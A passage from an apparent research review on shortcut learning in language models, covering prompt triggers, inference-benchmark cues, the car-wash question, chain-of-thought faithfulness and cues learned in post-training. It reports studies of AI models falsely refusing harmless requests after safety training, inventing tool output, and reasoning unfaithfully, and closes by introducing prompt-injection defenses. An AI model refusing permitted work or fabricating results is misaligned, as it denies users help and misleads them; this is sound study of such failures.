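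Such training experiments also do not show that the finished model ignores instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on 1,030 good responses with the instructions deleted. In comparisons scored by another language model, the resulting model beat a normally tuned version 43.3% of the time, while the untuned model did so 2.4% of the time. The responses alone could not have taught the model which response belongs to which instruction, so it must have learned this in pretraining. Before any tuning, the model already gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to another instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after normal tuning.

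This could explain a newer result. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on instructions with missing, shuffled, replaced or misspelled words. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 66.0 on general knowledge and 58.4 on arithmetic after training only on altered instructions, and 65.8 and 58.4 after training on intact ones. Most alterations affected only a quarter of the words, so a person could still understand many of the instructions. The tests also depend little on instruction tuning, since the untuned model scored 65.8 and 56.3.

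### Shortcut or default?

The misleading prompts are the strongest case for treating these failures as shortcuts. The cue would be the form of the input (two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no"), and the response would be a judgement about whether one sentence follows from the other. At least T0++ and Flan-T5 meet the third of the three conditions in the opening section, because they often keep judging inference when a new question changes the meaning of the prompt but not the cue.

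There is much less evidence for the other two conditions. The first is that the cue predicts the response in training. That is likely for Flan-T5, whose tuning included inference tasks, but T0's tuning left them out, so its tendency must come from similar tasks or from pretraining. To test the second, researchers would have to keep the misleading question but present the texts in a less familiar form, then see whether the model answers the question. The models' slower learning with "agree" and "disagree" shows that they are sensitive to wording, but not that a familiar pair of sentences triggers inference.

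The experiments do establish that models have a task prior, which is the response they usually give to a familiar kind of input, regardless of the current instruction. People's answers to the irrelevant prompts show that they have one too, but they set it aside when the prompt clearly asks for something else.

GPT-4's results suggest that better models do this more often, but GPT-4 is the newest model in the comparison with humans, and by 2026 it was several generations old. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer for newer models. It tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 templates, and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring, for example from comparing the probabilities of fixed answers or rejecting correct answers that were worded differently. The older experiments on prompts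 used similar scoring, which may explain part of the gap between "yes" and "agree".

Being less sensitive to wording is an advantage only if a model still responds to changes in meaning. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) follows up Webson and Pavlick's work by searching for prompts unrelated to the task that still steer a model's answers. According to *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Camassa and Shiller (2026) found that models can stop following an explicit instruction after repeated examples that contradict it. Scores on standard capability tests poorly predicted how easily this happened, so resistance to misleading patterns may not simply improve with general ability. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separately measures whether a model can do a familiar task and whether it follows an instruction that conflicts with that task, because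 researchers need to know that the model can do the task to tell a strong habit from a lack of skill.

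## 2023–2026: surface cues in the reasoning of large language models

Large language models can pick up misleading cues from their training data or from the examples in a prompt. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of shortcut "instinctive" and the second "acquired". Acquired shortcuts are easier to study because a researcher can plant the cue in the examples and know exactly how they link it to the answer.

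### Cues planted in the prompt's examples

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave language models four labelled reviews and added a trigger to those with one of the labels. One trigger was the sentence "This is a shortcut." If it follows every positive review, a model can match the example labels either by judging the reviews or by answering "positive" whenever the trigger appears. At test time, the trigger followed reviews with the other label, so a model that relied on it would get them wrong.

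The table shows results for OPT, a family of open models whose names give their size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Film reviews, no trigger | Points lost, one-word trigger | Points lost, sentence trigger | Product reviews: points lost, sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 |
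| OPT-13B | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

Putting the trigger only in the examples, or only in the test reviews, changed accuracy by just a few points, so the harm came from the link between trigger and label. A biblical or Shakespearean writing style, a more realistic cue than a stray sentence, also worked as a trigger.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on planted cues. Their results on film reviews support this, but on product reviews the sentence trigger lowered the largest OPT model's score the least. Their comparison of two GPT-2 models is even weaker evidence. The one-word trigger lowered the smaller model's score by only about one point on average, but that model scored around 50% without any trigger, so it could hardly do the task.

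In another test, a trigger in one of eight examples did more harm than triggers in four. This is hard to explain if the model simply tracks how often trigger and label occur together, since more examples with triggers should strengthen that link.

### Hypotheses the model already knows

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether models take the shortcut of accepting a hypothesis because it is familiar from pretraining, whatever the premise. One of their pairs has the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They kept the names and replaced the rest of the premise with material from other pairs, giving "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail the hypothesis. They separately asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false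 or unknown.

When a model's own answer indicated that it had learned the hypothesis, it was about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment". The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. The LLaMA and PaLM models had no instruction tuning, so pretraining alone can produce this bias.

Some of these errors may come from misunderstanding the task. A person who is told that Bush resided in Texas, and asked whether it is true that he is a Texan politician, might say yes simply because he is one. But the prompts offered "neutral" as an answer and included four worked examples with explanations, which should have made the task fairly clear. Also, about one in ten of the new premises entailed the hypothesis by accident, though this should affect familiar and unfamiliar hypotheses alike.

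McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, based on how common the wording is. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the other way round. Specific expressions tend to be rarer than general ones, so a model can often guess the direction of an entailment from which wording is rarer. When the premise had the rarer wording, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly. This cue exists in ordinary language, unlike the misleading cues in SNLI, which came from the workers' habits.

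*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how such frequencies could outweigh the evidence in a prompt. It treats a model as choosing a "task" t, such as a relation to report, for a "key" k, such as a name. The prior for each task is its share of the key's occurrences in the pretraining text:

π(t | k) = c(t, k) / C(k)

Here c(t, k) counts how often the task and the key occur together, and C(k) is the total over all tasks. In an example from Song and colleagues' survey, a model told that Bill Gates went to "Microsoft Building 99" may report that he founded Microsoft, although the sentence describes a visit. Suppose, with invented counts, that 900 of 1,000 passages about Gates and Microsoft concern the founding and 10 concern a visit. The priors are then 0.9 and 0.01, so the evidence in the prompt must favor a visit by more than 90 to 1 to outweigh them.

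The same survey reports a case where the task itself is rare. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) but below 3% on all the others, although the procedure is the same for every shift.

### Six cues and four ways of prompting

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a test collection called Shortcut Suite to test eight chat models on six cues. Three are the HANS rules (lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent). For the other three, they altered MNLI pairs by adding a true phrase with a negation to the hypothesis, repeating a phrase such as "red is red" at different positions, or rewriting the premise in biblical English. They prompted the models with and without three worked examples, and with and without asking for a chain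 of thought (reasoning steps written before the answer).

The table gives accuracy for GPT-4 and the largest LLaMA 2 chat model. "Steps" means the prompt included a request for a chain of thought.

| Model and prompt | MNLI | Overlap, entailment | Overlap, non-entailment | Subsequence, non-entailment | Constituent, non-entailment | Negated phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 85.6% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
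| GPT-4, examples | 83.9% | 96.7% | 99.3% | 71.3% | 92.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4, steps | 81.3% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4, examples and steps | 83.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 66.0% | 88.0% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA2-70B, question only | 57.7% | 66.9% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA2-70B, examples | 57.8% | 100.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 45.2% |
| LLaMA2-70B, steps | 60.3% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 44.7% | 25.3% | 56.6% |
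| LLaMA2-70B, examples and steps | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 38.4% | 58.5% |

GPT-4 did well on both halves of the overlap test, so it had not simply switched to answering "non-entailment". Yet adding phrases like "and green is not red" lowered its accuracy by 31 points. It also answered "contradiction" more often, as a model relying on negation words would, whereas the models that Naik and colleagues tested in 2018 answered "neutral" more often in a similar test. Part of GPT-4's drop probably comes from the oddness of the added text, because adding repeated phrases without a negation also lowered its accuracy, to 67.4%. Still, other cues clearly affected GPT-4 despite its perfect score on overlap.

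The 3.6% for LLaMA2-70B resembles BERT's results from 2019. With three examples in the prompt, the model answered "entailment" to almost everything in the overlap test and averaged 51.8% over the two halves, close to chance. With a chain of thought and no examples, the average rose to 72.1%, so writing out steps did more than change the model's default answer.

Three random MNLI pairs are very unlikely to teach a model the overlap rule, because so few MNLI pairs have full overlap. They may instead have changed which labels the models prefer. For GPT-3.5, adding them raised accuracy on the entailment half from 69.5% to 93.3% and lowered it on the other half from 83.8% to 38.7%. When Yuan and colleagues took the examples from the shortcut tests instead, accuracy was 86.3% on the entailment half and 90.3% on the other half. Scores on this test therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

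The evidence on model size is mixed here too. With examples in the prompt, LLaMA 2's accuracy on the overlap non-entailment pairs was 75.3% at 7 billion parameters, 48.5% at 13 billion and 3.6% at 70 billion. Without examples, the three sizes scored 40.0%, 42.2% and 40.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts unless they write out their reasoning, but that conclusion mainly describes the LLaMA results with examples. Bandel and colleagues had found that larger fine-tuned models were less prone to shortcuts, and GPT-4 did far better than any of the LLaMA models.

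### What a HANS score still measures

HANS has been public since 2019, so later models may well have trained on copies of it. GPT-4 probably did not memorise the whole dataset, because it got every overlap non-entailment pair right but missed more than a quarter of the subsequence ones, which were published in the same dataset. It could still have learned some of the simpler constructions from HANS itself or from the many papers that quote it. Testing it on new sentences with the same grammar would be a better way to check this than retesting it on HANS.

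Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS as a whole. McCoy and colleagues' online workers scored 76% and their linguists 97%, so the test was not yet too easy for this model. Min and colleagues then gave the model a graph of each sentence's meaning, showing who does what to whom, which might be expected to help with HANS pairs. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%.

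Sentences with the same meaning can have quite different graphs, and these differences pushed GPT-4o towards "non-entailment". This bias happened to help on HANS, where small differences often matter. Several debiasing methods described earlier also raised HANS scores partly by making models predict "non-entailment" more often.

Overlap also predicts accuracy on metaphorical sentences, but for a different reason. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) used a language model to rewrite metaphorical sentences from five inference datasets as literal ones. Accuracy then fell on all five datasets for Qwen2.5-72B, the best model they tested, though it should have risen if metaphors were the main difficulty. The distance in the table is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the premise into the hypothesis, so a higher distance means less overlap.

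| Dataset | Accuracy, metaphorical | Accuracy, literal | Distance, metaphorical | Distance, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6.1 | 24.2 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12.4 | 35.2 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101.4 | 108.4 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27.3 | 36.3 |

Accuracy fell most where the rewriting increased the distance most. Faulty paraphrases caused some of the loss. For example, one turned Chanel's "muse" into a model, which changed the right answer.

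The HANS overlap rule does not necessarily explain these errors. In one non-entailment pair, the premise is "And they felt it rising, rising" and the hypothesis replaces "it" with "the carpet". The model classified this pair correctly, but it switched to "entailment" when a paraphrase of the premise removed most of the shared words. The overlap rule predicts the opposite. The shared words may have helped the model by making the one relevant difference easy to find.

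### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In a later test of 53 models, 42 recommended walking when asked once, and only five recommended driving every time when asked ten times.

The failure resembles an overlap error in that a familiar cue (a short distance means walking) outweighs something the question implies but doesn't state. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied it in a paper that first appeared in March 2026 and that they later revised substantially. They began with seven open models and measured each one's preference as

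s(x) = log p(WALK | x) − log p(DRIVE | x)

where x is the question. A positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.2 means that the model considers "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and asked the same question about getting coffee, where walking a short way makes sense. A model that understood the goal should recommend driving to the car wash at every distance.

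| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee | First distance that favours driving, car wash | First distance that favours driving, coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.8 | 26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9 | 8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.4 | 6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | 0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

In every model, the two curves had much the same shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The goal of washing the car shifted the curve towards driving but did not flatten it. The models therefore took the goal into account, but weighed it against distance when it should have determined the answer at any distance.

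A sloping curve isn't always a mistake, because a sensible adviser might become even more confident about driving as the distance grows. GPT-OSS-120B's slope is therefore not a problem as long as its score stays negative. The other six models clearly fail because their scores are positive at short distances.

The March version also reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. The revision shows that this ratio depends heavily on how the researchers edit the question. For Qwen3.5-27B, the ratio was 9.2 when they replaced the distance with 100 kilometres and the goal with buying a coffee, but only 1.2 when they made both phrases vaguer. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio as a rough ranking.

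These scores also measure only a model's immediate preference, because the models wrote nothing before choosing. In a broader set of questions, they could write freely. On the questions in which some object has to be at the destination, Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed all six phrasings of the car-wash question, was right 78.3% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B, which had passed all six, was right only 31.7%.

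### Removing the constraint

A model that always recommends driving would get the car-wash question right without considering the car, and would get full marks on a test made up only of such questions. Li and colleagues' broader set therefore included variants without the hidden constraint, such as collecting a gift card from the car wash, where walking is fine. In the March version, 12 of 14 models did worse on these variants than on the originals. However, the variants differed from the originals by an average of ten words, so something other than the constraint could have caused the lower scores.

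For the revision, they built 100 closer pairs. Each edit changes one fact, alters the length by at most two words and reverses the action that human raters prefer. In July 2026, ten models answered every question seven times. The main measure is selectivity:

S = P(respects the constraint | it applies) − P(makes the same choice | it is removed)

A model has a selectivity of 1 if it recommends driving only when the car has to be there, and 0 if it always recommends driving or always recommends walking.

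When the constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 always made the demanding choice that respected it. With the constraint removed, it still made that choice 18.4% of the time and otherwise gave the preferred answer. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, is 0.816. By majority answer, it adapted correctly in 81 of the 100 pairs and made the demanding choice both with and without the constraint in the other 19.

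| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first in accuracy on the constrained questions alone, and GPT-5.4 ranks above GPT-OSS-120B. When the models are ranked by selectivity, Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer first and GPT-5.4 falls below GPT-OSS-120B. The human figure is somewhat too high because Li and colleagues calculated it from the same ratings they used to choose the pairs, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's tiny lead over people means little.

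Selectivity corrects for a constant preference much as averaging over both halves of HANS does. It equals twice the average accuracy on the two versions, minus 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average is 0.908, and 2 × 0.908 − 1 is again 0.816.

Grading by a model can introduce the same error as one-sided testing. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade answers to both the constrained and unconstrained versions of the questions. When they included a description of the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the unconstrained questions as wrong. Without the description, it graded all of them correctly.

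On average, the ten models respected the need for an object to be at the destination only 73% of the time, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for other kinds of constraint, such as a sofa being too heavy to carry. GPT-5.4 respected it 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. Stating the constraint outright helped mainly the models that tended to miss it, and adding an equally long clause without that information had almost no effect. This suggests that the weaker models could apply the constraint when it was stated but often failed to infer it.

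The car-wash failure is partly a shortcut by the three conditions in the opening section. For six of the seven open models, changing the distance reverses the answer although it shouldn't. But changing the goal also changes their scores, which wouldn't happen if they relied on distance alone. Training text surely often links short distances with walking, though Li and colleagues did not measure this.

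### Does writing out the reasoning help?

A chain of thought could make a model check whether a cue supports its answer, or it could help the model justify an answer that the cue has already determined. Yuan and colleagues give an example of the latter from Gemini-Pro. The premise is "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", and the hypothesis is that the professor recommended them. The model restated the overlap rule as an argument in four numbered steps, calling the two statements "syntactically identical" and concluding that the hypothesis follows.

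In another of their examples, a model reached the correct answer despite faulty reasoning. Given the premise "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", it argued that the managers may have introduced the bankers and called the hypothesis that they did "true given the premise". It then answered "neutral", which contradicts this reasoning.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, asking models to reason in steps usually improved accuracy, but not always. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on the constituent non-entailment pairs from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered it on the subsequence non-entailment pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%. LLaMA3-70B's accuracy rose from 11.1% to 71.6% on the constituent non-entailment pairs but fell from 83.9% to 48.5% on the matching entailment pairs, so the average of the two rose by much less, from 47.5% to 60.1%.

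Another model also checked the written steps for contradictions. On the overlap non-entailment pairs, only 11.3% of GPT-4's explanations passed, although all of its answers were right. The check may be at fault, so the low pass rate is weaker evidence than it seems that GPT-4 didn't use the steps to reach its answers. A good explanation of why "The actor encouraged the lawyer" doesn't follow has to mention both that sentence and the premise, in which the lawyer did the encouraging. The checking model could easily count the two as a contradiction.

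On the car-wash pairs, Li and colleagues added "Think step by step" to the prompt for four models, which changed selectivity by between −0.013 and +0.009. They also tested a prompt that asked for a list of necessary conditions and one that asked for the steps and resources the goal requires. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a reliable change. DeepSeek R1's selectivity rose by 0.041 when the prompt asked for steps and resources. Some of the models already reason by default, and the study did not vary how much they reasoned, so these results don't show that reasoning is useless.

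The March version reported that listing the conditions improved the results of two of three models by six to nine points. The revision separates constrained from unconstrained questions. For Llama 4 Scout, the share of constrained questions it got right in all ten attempts fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came from the unconstrained questions, where the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

Whether an answer depends on the written steps is easier to test in a model built for the purpose. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks on two-step arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. A typical example is

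2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

since 18 − 19 is −1, which wraps around to 96. After training, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number. If it becomes 50, a network that uses the written step should answer 50 − 19 = 31, while one that works directly from the question should still answer 96.

Both kinds of network emerged, depending on how many errors Wang and colleagues had put in the training data. The networks used the written steps when these contained few errors, but learned to ignore them above a certain error rate. With errors in 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps, a single network changed its method during training, though it kept writing the step throughout. It first used the step, then its answers became uncertain whenever the step and question disagreed, and finally it worked from the question alone, which was more reliable.

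When the first step was harder to compute, the networks kept using the written version at higher error rates, apparently because it simplified the rest of the task. If large models do the same, written reasoning should matter most on problems that are hard to answer directly, and least where a cue such as word overlap gives an easy answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of cue in a second task, with questions of the form (a − b) × c, where some values of c, such as 0, make an answer of 0 much more likely. They conclude that such cues make networks bypass the written step more often. Their test can't fully establish this, because when c is 0 the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, so even a network that used the step would keep its answer after the edit. The networks also learned only by predicting the next symbol. Many reasoning models have further training that rewards correct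 final answers, which could make them depend on their written steps either more or less.

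## 2023–2026: cues that instruction and safety training teach

Most of the instruction failures described so far, such as T0++ judging inference when its prompt asked about grammar, have not been traced to the training examples that taught them. Researchers can now look for such examples because some developers publish the data they use in the later stages of training. Researchers can also plant a cue in training data and see what the model learns from it.

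### Sentence form as a cue

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a cue more abstract than a shared word. They call it a syntactic template, meaning the order of word classes in a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, name, participle. If training questions with this template are usually about geography, a model could learn to answer any such question with a place. One trained model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template.

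To see whether training can create such a link, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, had its own template. They tested five versions of each template, shown here for countries.

| Version | Change | Text between "Paris" and the missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" |
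| Synonym | Similar words, same form | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" |
| Antonym | Opposite words, same form | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" |
| Disfluent | Random words, same form | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, new form | A sentence beginning "One would be correct to state that" |

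In the in-domain test, a fact appeared in the template for its own type of fact. In the cross-domain test, it appeared in a template for a different type, for example a country fact in the template for genres. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Version | 1B, own template | 1B, other | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
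| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The models' scores on the exact, synonym and antonym versions fell by 0.37 to 0.54 when the template changed. Memorised pairs, such as Paris and France, can't explain the drop, because a model that had only learned the pairs would do equally well with any template. Exact wording can't explain it either, since synonyms worked just as well. Shaib and colleagues conclude that sentence form can override meaning.

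The disfluent row is a problem for that conclusion. Those prompts have the same order of word classes as the others, yet the models got at most 24% of them right with the correct template, so a prompt evidently had to make some sense as well as have the right form. The antonym scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the country version replaces "have" with "lack" and "association" with "detachment", and lacking a detachment is much the same as having an association.

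The cross-domain errors are also hard to interpret because Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the templates vague. No sentence stated whether the answer should be a country or an occupation, so a model could infer this only from the template. When a sentence about Catalonia used the template for what kind of thing something is, a model completed it with "province" where the test expected "Spain". This counts as an error, but the model had been trained to complete that template this way. The experiment shows that models readily learn to infer the kind of answer from the form of a sentence. It does not show whether they would still do so when the words clearly ask for something else.

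### Sentence form in ready-made models

To test models that were already trained, Shaib and colleagues rewrote prompts from Flan, a large collection of instruction data, in the same ways. For each input, they counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered the exact prompt correctly, and as cross-domain otherwise. The table shows the results with synonyms.

| Model | Tweet sentiment, in-domain | Tweet sentiment, cross-domain | Inference, in-domain | Inference, cross-domain |
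|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The method itself causes part of each drop. If a model fails on a prompt for any reason, it will probably also fail on a version with a few words replaced by synonyms, and the method puts all such prompts in the cross-domain group.

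Some of the scores probably also rest on very few prompts. Shaib and colleagues don't report the prompt counts, but all of GPT-4o's sentiment scores are fractions that 16 in-domain and 14 cross-domain prompts would produce (11/16 = 0.69 and 5/14 = 0.36). If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. Llama 4 Maverick's sentiment scores would fit six and nine prompts. On inference, GPT-4o scored 0.89 when the instruction was random words and 0.44 when it contained synonyms, which is hard to explain under any theory.

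Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these prompts, so its results are the most useful. Shaib and colleagues call the link to training data speculative for GPT-4o.

Several comparisons showed no drop. With random words, GPT-4o scored 0.50 on sentiment both in-domain and cross-domain, and GPT-4o-mini did better cross-domain (0.44) than in-domain (0.25). Shaib and colleagues took Llama 4 Maverick's flat inference scores as a sign that it had memorised answers. A task prior would also produce flat scores, since a model can recognise a familiar task from the input and answer options alone. GPT-4o-mini looks like it relied on such a prior when, given a cheerful tweet and the question "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", it answered "positive". The error resembles T0++'s answers to misleading prompts, and could occur without any learned link between sentence form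 and subject.

### From odd answers back to the data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it shows that changing the training data changes the error. It studies Tülu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, whose developers released all of its training data. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to disagree with users who are wrong. About 250 of these prompts credit someone with an invention that wasn't theirs, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses reject the claim. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims about inventions as well. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had.

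Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples. The model denied fewer real inventions when the data contained fewer false ones. Adding correctly answered questions about real inventions also reduced these denials. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so the model could learn to reject those without denying real ones. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts lowered the general rate of denials too, so other examples had contributed. The retraining did not include the full later stage of reinforcement learning, which can weaken or strengthen such habits.

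They linked other odd responses to the data in the same way, though not always with retraining.

| Cue in the prompt | Pattern in the training data | Tülu 3's response |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | About 2,000 uses of this word, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Code that nobody asked for |
| A question about who made an AI model | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity | A claim that its own developer, Ai2, made other companies' models |
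| LaTeX, a notation for formulas | Found in 23% of prompts in one maths dataset, where 65% of responses use a Python tool | Invented output from the tool, which the model can't run |
| Headings such as "Context:" | Data-extraction tasks that ask for short answers | Short answers to reasoning problems |

For the last two cues, Murray and colleagues changed the format of test questions but not their content. Adding LaTeX to maths problems made Tülu 3 use the Python tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. Putting 1,500 reasoning questions into the data-extraction format shortened its answers by 70% on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, changed very little. These two cases therefore meet the first two conditions in the opening section, because the cue predicts the response in the training data and changing only the cue changes the response.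 The invention questions meet the first and third, because the model still gives a denial when the invention is real.

To find such patterns, a language model first lists features of every training prompt and response. A program then takes the unwanted feature of an odd response, finds the 1,000 most similar features among the training responses, and counts which prompt features occur most often with them. For unrequested code, formal vocabulary in the prompt occurred with 831 of the 1,000. A high count could mean only that a feature is common throughout the data, so the counts are more useful for finding possible patterns than for confirming them.

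Murray and colleagues also searched for similar failures in commercial models from late 2025. Their program writes prompts from combinations of features, has another model score how inappropriate each response is, and favours features that appear in the worst cases. The weight of a feature a is

w(a) = Σ sⱼ, summed over the saved prompts that have feature a

where sⱼ is the score of prompt j. In one case they report, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

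After the search, all 75 prompts saved for GPT-5.1 produced unjustified refusals, compared with 1% of those saved for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates come from the worst prompts the program could find, so they don't show how often the models wrongly refuse in ordinary use. Most failures persisted after small changes in wording, which suggests that the cues are broader than particular words. Because the companies don't publish their training data, outsiders can't check what trained the models to respond this way.

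### Refusals set off by words

Safety training is a likely source of shortcuts because it pairs one kind of request with a very uniform response. XSTest, a test collection from 2023, checks whether models refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) notes that several such tests have found false refusals, and that Shi and colleagues (2024) traced them to models paying too much attention to harmful words. Learned cues can also have the opposite effect. Shaib and colleagues found that associations with sentence form can make refusals less reliable.

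Harmless wording can also cue a refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. For example, one training request asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part, which left a request to open the cabinet "legally and securely". They then reworded this request three times, moving further from the original each time.

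They started with a version of Llama 3 that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. The training minimised

α · L_refuse + (1 − α) · L_answer

where L_refuse is the error on harmful requests paired with refusals, and L_answer is the error on harmless requests paired with normal answers. The table shows how often the model then refused the harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | Mixed training (α = 0.2) |
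|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Some details removed | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column shows little about cues, because a model trained only on refusals could have learned to refuse everything. The last column is more informative because the model was also trained on normal answers. It refused less often as the requests became less like the harmful ones.

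In another experiment, Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless training examples, one of about 22,000 general instructions and one of 248 requests made by removing the harmful parts of harmful requests. The model refused 95.8% of a set of school maths problems when trained with the general instructions, but 1.0% when trained with the 248 modified requests. On harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, the rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, still far above the 16.8% before safety training. Refusals of harmful requests also fell slightly.

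The matched examples act like the counterexamples that researchers added to MNLI, since they show the cue with a different answer. But learning a few cues doesn't explain the maths result well. School maths problems have little in common with requests to commit crimes, so a model that refuses nearly all the maths problems has learned something much broader. It may have learned to tell the two training sets apart by their style, and to refuse anything that didn't resemble the general instructions.

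### Training against injected instructions

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model may read, such as a web page or email. Some developers train models to ignore such instructions, using examples of attacks and ordinary requests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined how two of these training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, affect the way models handle harmless requests in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*.

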